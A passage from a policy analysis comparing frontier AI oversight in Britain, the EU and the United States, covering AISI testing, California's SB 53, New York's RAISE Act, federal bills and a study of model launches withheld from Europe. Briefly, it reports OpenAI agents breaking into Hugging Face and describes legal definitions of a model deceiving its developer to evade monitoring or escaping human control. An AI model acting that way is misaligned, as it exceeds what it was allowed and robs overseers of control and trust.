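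The Mythos evaluation shows a strength of testing by agreement, because AISI could examine the model without waiting for Anthropic to put it on general sale in Britain. A regulator whose powers depend on a sale might have had to argue over its right to see the model.

### What the institute cannot do

AISI cannot demand access to a model or know whether a developer has shown it every model. It also cannot compel a company to disclose an incident or delay a launch. Access, disclosure and delays all depend on agreements that a company could end.

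AISI's access to models was poor at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley. The committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that by May 2026 a minister could describe AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. Engagement need not mean that every company submits every model, but access has clearly improved without a statute.

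AISI's skill is probably one reason companies cooperate. They get free advice from people who can find faults their own staff missed. While the government was promising to legislate, they also had reason to show that cooperation works, but that incentive weakens if they conclude that no bill is coming. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's pre-release access to models, which its way of working depends on, has been under threat.

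Voluntary disclosure has limits even when companies cooperate. The committee chair Liam Byrne told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security or commercial reasons for the redactions, but under British law the company itself decides whether such reasons are good enough.

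AISI also depends on the companies it tests, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. They control its access to their models and help pay for its grants. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. AISI's findings on jailbreaks suggest that it is willing to report bad news, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had softened or withheld a report.

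Open-weight models are a partial exception to the access problem. Anyone can download them, so AISI can test them without permission. But these tests come after release, when the developer cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

### Three institutions compared

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and got its current name in June 2025. CAISI works much as AISI does, with more emphasis on technical standards. It has also tested Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's after their release.

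| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for its work with developers | Agreement | Mostly agreement | The AI Act |
| What it sees before release | The model, if the developer agrees | The model, if the developer agrees | A report on risks and tests, from signatories of the Code |
| Can it demand access? | No | No | Yes, to check compliance with the Act |
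| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

AISI can have access to a model for days or weeks before launch, including versions without the usual safeguards. At that stage the AI Office, which has the strongest powers, may have only the developer's own description of the model. Its right to demand the weights and source code matters most after launch, if it suspects that description was wrong.

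Companies may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer who finds a serious flaw the week before a launch can discuss it with AISI without handing evidence to an enforcer. This is a reasonable argument for separating testing from enforcement, but it does not show that enforcement is unnecessary, because the companies that most need outside scrutiny may be the least willing to invite it.

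AISI, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office do not have to accept one another's test results. AI has no equivalent of the OECD agreement under which regulators accept each other's chemical studies. AISI and its American counterpart came closest in late 2024, when they jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published shared reports. A developer can include AISI's findings in its report to the AI Office, but a good result from AISI does not establish that the developer has complied with EU law.

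### What joint testing has achieved

The safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, Kenya, South Korea, Canada and Australia. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain now chairs.

Its joint exercises have mostly been about how to test. In the first, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, which Singapore led, participants tested two models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that using one AI model to grade another's answers was not reliable enough without human checks. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive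 information and hacking.

This groundwork is useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if one allows it more attempts, and then neither government can sensibly rely on the other's report. But the first two exercises used models that were already public. The network has not produced a test result that its members must accept, so a developer still has to deal with each government separately.

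### Could Britain leave the law to Brussels?

Britain could decide that it does not need its own law because the EU already has one. To sell in Europe, the leading developers have to evaluate their models and protect the weights, and British users benefit from both without Parliament passing a law. Britain could then spend its money on testing, where AISI is already strong.

The size of the British market also seems to favour this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the AI industry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most advanced models.

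Britain could regulate California companies through their British sales, as the AI Act does through their European sales. Its market is too small for it to impose very costly demands, but developers that serve Europe have already paid most of the cost of complying with a familiar law (F in the worked example). A British law that accepted the same evidence would add only a little to F, and access to even a modest British market would be worth that. Developers would have much less reason to comply with a British law that demanded different tests.

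A more serious problem with relying on Brussels is that Britain has no vote on EU law. The EU kept the main duties for frontier models when it revised the AI Act in July 2026, but Britain could not have stopped it from weakening them. British experts do have some informal influence. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice, and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser comes from Oxford. Such advice can improve the details of a rule, but it cannot stop the member states from dropping the rule.

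Britain cannot enforce the Act either. Only the EU can investigate and fine a developer that misleads the AI Office about its tests. A developer might also leave British customers without some of the filters it applies to European accounts. Serious incident reports go to Brussels, and Britain has no equivalent right to receive them. If a model reaches Britain before the EU, AISI's voluntary test might be the only outside check in the meantime.

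Developers that sell only in Britain would fall outside the Act. This hardly matters at the frontier today, because the leading laboratories all want foreign customers. It could matter more if the government succeeds in building a domestic industry. In October the government added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies.

Internal deployment is the largest gap. Some readings of the AI Act would cover internal use, but even the most persuasive of them depends on the developer's staff using the model inside the EU. Google DeepMind could therefore argue that EU law does not cover a London team's use of an unreleased model. British law does not cover that use either.

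AISI warned Burnham about the same activity in a letter on 29 November, saying that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". AISI was highly uncertain how far this would go, but thought that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Better testing cannot fully make up for a missing law if the testers doubt that current methods will be enough.

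Relying on Brussels therefore works fairly well for models sold in both markets, but badly for models that companies keep in-house. A government that mainly feared misuse by the public could accept this, but Burnham says he is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which could happen before a model goes on sale.

### A flexible British regulator

Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based British regulator for the most advanced AI development. In such a system, Parliament sets broad duties, such as keeping severe risks at an acceptable level, and the regulator decides what they require in practice and can change its guidance as models change, without waiting for a new act. The proposal goes beyond the point-of-use approach because it covers how companies develop a model as well as how customers use it.

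Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* has since made a political case for this, citing polls in which as many as 89 percent of respondents supported AI regulation. Such figures depend heavily on the question asked, and people who favour "regulation" may want different things, such as a licence for frontier developers or a ban on deepfakes.

The government in effect objects that AI has so many applications that the law should deal with nearly all of it according to how people use it, as Narayan argued in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is a good reason not to make every small software company answer to an AI regulator. It is a weaker reason to exempt the few frontier developers, since a hospital or a bank cannot check whether the model it buys could help someone make a pathogen. Narayan's wording also allows exceptions, and frontier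 models are the obvious candidates.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would go further than Ritchie and colleagues by having one body oversee AI throughout the economy. That would close more gaps, but the regulator would have to both handle complaints about recruitment software and assess frontier models. The business committee's proposed duty on developers to prevent harm is closer to the principles-based approach. That committee's list of gaps points to a weakness in the approach, because Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable. A company told only to keep risks "acceptable" cannot know what it must do until the regulator or a court decides.

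A developer might also move. A British rule on training or internal use would apply only to work done in Britain, so Google DeepMind could avoid it by doing that work in California. Whether it would do so depends on how burdensome the rule is. Sending AISI a report on each powerful internal model and letting its staff run tests would cost far less than moving a research laboratory. A requirement to wait six months for a licence before each training run might be costly enough to justify the move.

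A narrow British law could fill the main gaps without copying the AI Act. It could accept a developer's European documents for models on sale, and give AISI the right to examine powerful models before a company uses them widely inside Britain. It could also require developers to report serious incidents to AISI when they report them to Brussels. A separate regulator could handle penalties, so AISI's testers would not have to become enforcers. The law would still not cover a model that a company used only in California. For that, Britain would need either the developer's cooperation or an agreement with the United States.

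## The United States: strict states under a light federal regime

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. Its law therefore covers a model that a company uses only inside its San Francisco laboratory, which British law does not cover and EU law may not. Congress has passed no comparable statute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists three states with frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois. The United States therefore has a lighter regime at the federal level than in several of its states. A company can move between states much more easily than between countries, so if strict rules drive laboratories away, the effect should appear first in the United States.

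### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

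A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it widely in-house, and protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades human control.

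Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

California lets the developer decide how safe a model has to be. The developer sets its own limits in its framework and can relax them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The Act gives the state no power to stop a release. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only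 large ones.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in was probably not reportable unless they had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

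### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The bill's initial version also required outside evaluations, but the enacted law did not, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

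Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the text with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

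The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk but is stricter in several ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, tell it who owns them and pay a share of its costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. Unlike California, however, New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in its original bill.

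Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois does, as CSIS notes, so its law is the strictest of the three on that point.

### What triggers each law

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the law covers a model if its developer sells access to it to a bank in Manhattan. It also covers a model trained in Buffalo for customers elsewhere. Like REACH, the law combines a market-access rule with a place-of-activity rule. A laboratory that closes its New York office must still comply for any model it sells in the state.

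SB 53 has no such clause. A company that trains a frontier model anywhere is a frontier developer, and it must publish a report when it releases one to anyone, anywhere. Read literally, the law covers a London laboratory with no customers in California. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, so a court would probably require some connection to California, such as an office or sales there.

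A laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Austin would keep that connection if it still had Californian customers. California could still require reports on the models sold there, but would have a weaker claim to information about a model the laboratory used only in Austin. The whistleblower rules are part of California's Labor Code and probably protect mainly people who work in the state. A laboratory that moved could therefore escape its duties to report on internally used models and protect whistleblowers more easily than the rest of the law.

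The internal-use reports could be valuable to other governments. Google DeepMind belongs to a company far above the revenue threshold, and SB 53 does not exempt models that its London staff use. New York may pass such reports to "other governmental entities". It does not define that term, so it could arguably share them with Britain's AI Security Institute. British law gives the institute no right to ask the company for the same information.

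### A weak test of the exit threat

In 2024, opponents of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, predicted that it would drive AI companies out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53, but the two differ greatly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

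Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He then set up an expert group to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure, followed.

If the laboratories stay in California under SB 53, that will not disprove the predictions about SB 1047. According to the statute, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying adds little to what they were doing. In the worked example, a laboratory moves when the local burden exceeds the cost of relocating, which was 2. If SB 53 imposes a burden of 0.1, every laboratory will stay, and would have stayed under a law ten times as burdensome. Their staying therefore cannot show whether the burden of SB 1047 would have been 1 or 10.

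The laws that pass are also a biased sample. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state bills failed, while the ones that became law mirrored industry practice. If legislators abandon any bill they think might make companies leave, no company will leave because of a law, whether or not the threats were sincere. There is no proof that this happened with SB 1047, and Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

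Leases and hiring would also be hard to interpret. A developer might build a data centre in Texas because electricity is cheap there, or open a New York office to be near its banking customers.

A better test would be a burdensome rule that a laboratory could escape by moving, such as a permit for each training run in the state. New York's registration requirement comes closest of the duties in either law, but it is a form that developers renew every two years, and a developer that moved away would still have to register if it sold a model in the state.

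### One set of documents for several regulators

In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or federal agreements. SB 53 allows much less, letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to California's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal standard.

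A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. Federal guidance can qualify as a standard, so California could enforce one that Washington had left voluntary. New York has a similar provision but also requires a copy of each report. Both provisions cover only incident reports, and neither state formally accepts compliance with EU rules as a substitute for compliance with its own.

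A developer can still reuse much of its work. For example, it can include the report that California requires on a new model in a longer document it already publishes, such as a model card. The table compares the main duties of a large developer in the two states with those of a developer that has signed the EU Code.

| Duty | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
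| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Write and follow it; the public version can be a summary |
| Report on a new model | Publish by release | Publish by release | Send to the AI Office before release |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Required, with exceptions |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries to the state | Regular risk summaries to the state | Coverage disputed |
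| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A developer that already complies with EU rules needs to do little more to comply with the state laws. It can adapt its European framework, but must add the summaries of internal use and meet New York's shorter deadline. Moving from state to EU compliance takes more work, because the EU also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation and requires reports of less extreme harms. In the worked example's terms, the state laws add very little to F for an exporter. They add more for a developer that sells only in the United States, which would otherwise have no legal duty to write these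 documents.

The different compute thresholds may matter less than they seem. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Developers seldom publish their compute totals, so the list probably misses newer models that the state laws cover.

CSIS doubts that the similarities are a de jure Brussels effect. The American threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued before the EU had finished the AI Act. Many of the same people and companies then worked on the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. California's and Europe's rules seem to have developed together, and both drew on what the laboratories were already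 doing.

### What Washington asks of developers

The federal government relies mostly on agreements with developers. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give it access to models before release. By then CAISI, its testing centre, had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The main exception that year was a compulsory export order, also in June.

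On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In early December, the six agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord goes further than California or New York by including an auditor, but it sets no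 fine for a company that breaks its promise.

### Attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. In 2025, Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December that year, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In it, he objected to "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a litigation task force and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

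An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and because there is no federal statute on frontier safety, SB 53 has little to conflict with. Only Congress can easily change that, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to pass a light national law that would override state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a law. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos had motivated her. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override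 targeted laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act in particular.

In July the two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would have created a "national, risk-based framework" (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would have overridden state law only on the catastrophic risks it addressed, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Lori Trahan's office said this had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. But the two state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, so the narrower clause still threatened them.

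House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act again, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Congress has therefore left both state laws in place, and New York's will take effect in January unless a court blocks it.

### One national rule or several state rules?

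AI companies and the administration argue that one national rule would be cheaper and clearer than many state rules. The differences between state rules are already growing. New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois requires outside evaluation. A Michigan bill would cover models based on the developer's spending on compute, so it could apply to models below the 10^26 threshold. Developers also cannot treat the states as entirely separate markets, because an evaluation done for Illinois covers the same model that Californians use.

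Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, and states are not well placed to assess them. California's reports go to an emergency agency and New York's to a financial regulator, while the federal government has CAISI's testers and classified intelligence about weapons.

So far, however, the extra burden looks small. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a Massachusetts bill follows the same model. A developer can write one framework for all the states and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. The burden would become serious if states required incompatible tests, but California, New York and Illinois have not done so.

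Supporters of state laws reply that a national rule may be weaker than the ones it replaces. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". He also said that state lawmakers have been a backstop while Congress stalled (ArcaMax). In July, ARI again objected to overriding the states and added that the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

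In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed, arguing that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Their proposal would prevent a weak national rule, but it would not give companies the single rule they want. As a compromise, Congress could override state law only where the federal duty is at least as strict. SB 53 already takes this approach to incident reports.

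### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

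The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations but adds a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary's power to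 halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Of the three bills, only SAFE currently has a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three, but President Trump can veto any of them.

Any of the three could make the United States stricter than Europe in some respects. The AI Act does not require a developer to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, and it may not cover internal deployment in California. Under SAFE, an American laboratory would still face the test before internal deployment if it stayed out of Europe or moved to Texas. To avoid the test, it would have to do the work in another country, and even then it might need to pass before selling the model in the United States.

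## Model releases withheld from Europe: 375 launches compared

A developer that finds a market's rules too strict or too unclear can launch there late, or not at all. If developers do this often, a country with lighter rules benefits because its people get new models first. The best count of such cases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation that also published Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast.

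### What the study counted

The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Using the United States as the baseline, they counted a release as a delay if it reached the EU or Britain later, and as a non-release if it never arrived there. They then used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each delay or non-release.

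Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, or roughly 41 and 26 releases. The sum is close to the study's total of 68 cases, so a model that reached both places late seems to count twice.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, but said other causes may have contributed. Nine cases seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fall into neither group.

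Data protection law was the main regulatory reason for withholding models from Europe, especially where companies had trained them on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people directly.

Meta held back about 26 percent of its releases from the EU and 15 percent from Britain, far more than the average. The overall figures therefore overstate how often the other three companies held back releases. If Meta accounted for a quarter of all releases, the rate for the other three together would be 6 percent in the EU and about 4 percent in Britain.

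The best models rarely reached Europe late. GovAI checked which model ranked first at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Britain never had to wait for the top model. The EU waited 71 days for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app in 2024, but European developers could build and sell products using the model through its API from the same day as Americans.

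Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either place. GovAI suggests this was because companies had built up their compliance teams and had more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had made the law clearer. But developers released several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI now thinks American national security policy may limit European access more than regulation does, partly because of the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

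### Nearly the same law, different regulators

Britain did not loosen its copy of the GDPR until 2025, so for most of the study period it had nearly the same data protection law as the EU. Companies still held back over 50% more releases in the EU than in Britain. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to training and running language models.

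Meta gave a similar reason in 2024, when it announced that it would withhold its future multimodal models (those that handle images, audio or video as well as text) from the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that a Meta representative told Axios that Britain would still get them because its regulators had been clearer about what the law required.

In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard was available in Britain, the United States and many other countries before it reached the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google for the EU, wanted details of how Bard complied with the GDPR. Its deputy commissioner said the chatbot would "not now launch this week", CoinGeek reported. Google launched it in the EU later that year after talks with regulators, according to Davies in *Why OpenAI’s Voice Mode, Meta’s Llama and Apple’s AI won’t be coming*. The text of the GDPR had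 not changed in the meantime. OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode also reached Britain before the EU, in 2024.

Enforcement may not explain the whole gap. The Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest online platforms, including Google and Meta, applies in the EU but not in Britain. Apple blamed it for withholding AI features from European iPhones. The EU also has 24 official languages, and missing language support was one of the non-regulatory causes in the study. The gap of four percentage points is only about 15 releases, so a few releases affected by such causes would noticeably change the comparison.

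Even so, Britain seems to have got models sooner mostly without a lighter law. A government that wants early access to foreign models may achieve more by having its regulator answer developers' questions quickly than by repealing duties. This approach has limits, since companies still delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain.

### Has the AI Act delayed any releases?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, when the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers.

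No launch delay clearly tied to the Act seems to have become public in the four months since enforcement began. This is weak evidence that the Act hasn't delayed launches, because a company can postpone one without announcing the delay or the reason. A few releases since August give some idea of how developers are responding.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with open weights, on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its open-source licence, Apache 2.0, applies worldwide, so a company in the EU can use the model on the same terms as anyone else. But Meta's model page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, does not class it as frontier AI because it is generally less capable than the company's Muse Spark models. Its release is therefore weak evidence about the Act's heaviest duties.

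Muse Spark 1.3 is a better test. Meta released it in September as its most capable model so far, but had not decided whether to publish the weights. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* connected this decision with the AI Act, whose exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. That was the outlet's interpretation, not a reason Meta gave. It is also unclear why the Act would make Meta keep the weights private, because without the exemption Meta's main duties would be the same whether the weights were open or closed. One possible reason is that safeguards are harder to maintain on a model that anyone can modify.

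The Chinese developer MiniMax's licence for MiniMax-H3, a video model from August 2026, excludes the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States. Shinku quotes the list of excluded territories in a Hugging Face post, *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. In its *Q&A About License*, MiniMax blames the complicated and fast-changing regulation of video models. Since the list includes Britain and the United States, the AI Act can hardly be the only cause.

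MiniMax complies with European rules for its general-purpose model M3, although it keeps another product out of Europe. Its *Terms & Policy* links to the public summary of M3's training data that the AI Act requires, which the company says is meant to support customers who want to use the model in the EU.

### How far to trust the stated causes

GovAI had to infer causes from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation for their delays, because they may want the rules changed or may not want to admit that a product was not ready. Two policy experts told Davies in 2024 that withholding products could be a way to pressure European policymakers, and one of them, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, called it "a great tactic". According to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), the European Parliament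 was by July 2026 considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI developers. The companies wanted such changes, but this does not show that Parliament was considering them because models had been withheld.

But withholding a product is an expensive way to lobby. In the worked example, the laboratory earned 40 in the strict foreign market and paid 3 to comply there. If the 40 is a year's revenue, missing all sales for 71 days would cost it about 8, or less if its foreign customers kept paying for an older model. A company that knew how to comply would usually rather pay the 3. Long delays therefore suggest companies do not know what would satisfy the regulator, or fear a demand much more expensive than paperwork, such as retraining a model without certain data.

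The best-documented cases are also supported by evidence from regulators. The Irish commission publicly confirmed that it was waiting for answers about Bard, and data protection authorities in 11 EU countries objected to Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' posts. GovAI's attributions are probably less reliable for minor models, whose absence from Europe attracted little attention.

The study's use of American launch dates as its baseline is a bigger weakness for judging the Brussels effect. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March but waits until June to launch it everywhere, because it wants its European documents ready first. Americans would have waited three months because of a European law, but the study would record no delay. It could therefore miss the cases in which EU rules affected other countries most.

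The count also treats a small research model the same as a flagship, and it may miss products and features that matter more to ordinary users. For example, Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the United States and were available in only eight EU countries by April 2025.

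All four companies in the study are American, and developers elsewhere may behave differently. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model, for example, does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A Chinese developer that earns little in Europe has less reason to work out what European law requires, so a study that included such companies might find more models withheld. A study that left out Meta would probably find fewer.

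Not every delay is a loss to Europeans. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that consumers are not missing out when a company cannot guarantee that a product respects the law, because the product is not yet safe to release. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. GovAI's figures can help with this, but they measure only how often Europeans had to wait, not what regulators obtained in return. Regulators sometimes obtain significant concessions. After the Irish commission took X to court, the company agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok.

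### How developers keep a model out of a country

Developers have several ways to geofence a model, and each lets some people through.

| Method | How it works | How people get through |
|---|---|---|
| List of supported countries | The terms of service allow use only in the countries on the list | The list stops nobody unless the developer also checks location |
| Network location | The service estimates the user's country from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | A virtual private network (VPN) makes the connection appear to come from another country |
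| Account and payment checks | The service asks for a phone number, billing address or bank card from a supported country | Some people have foreign accounts, borrow one or buy access from a reseller |
| Removing a feature | The service works everywhere but lacks, for example, voice mode in some countries | The same tricks work, since the service still has to establish where the user is |
| Licence terms | People in some places have no permission to use weights that they download | The developer cannot see who is running the model, or where |

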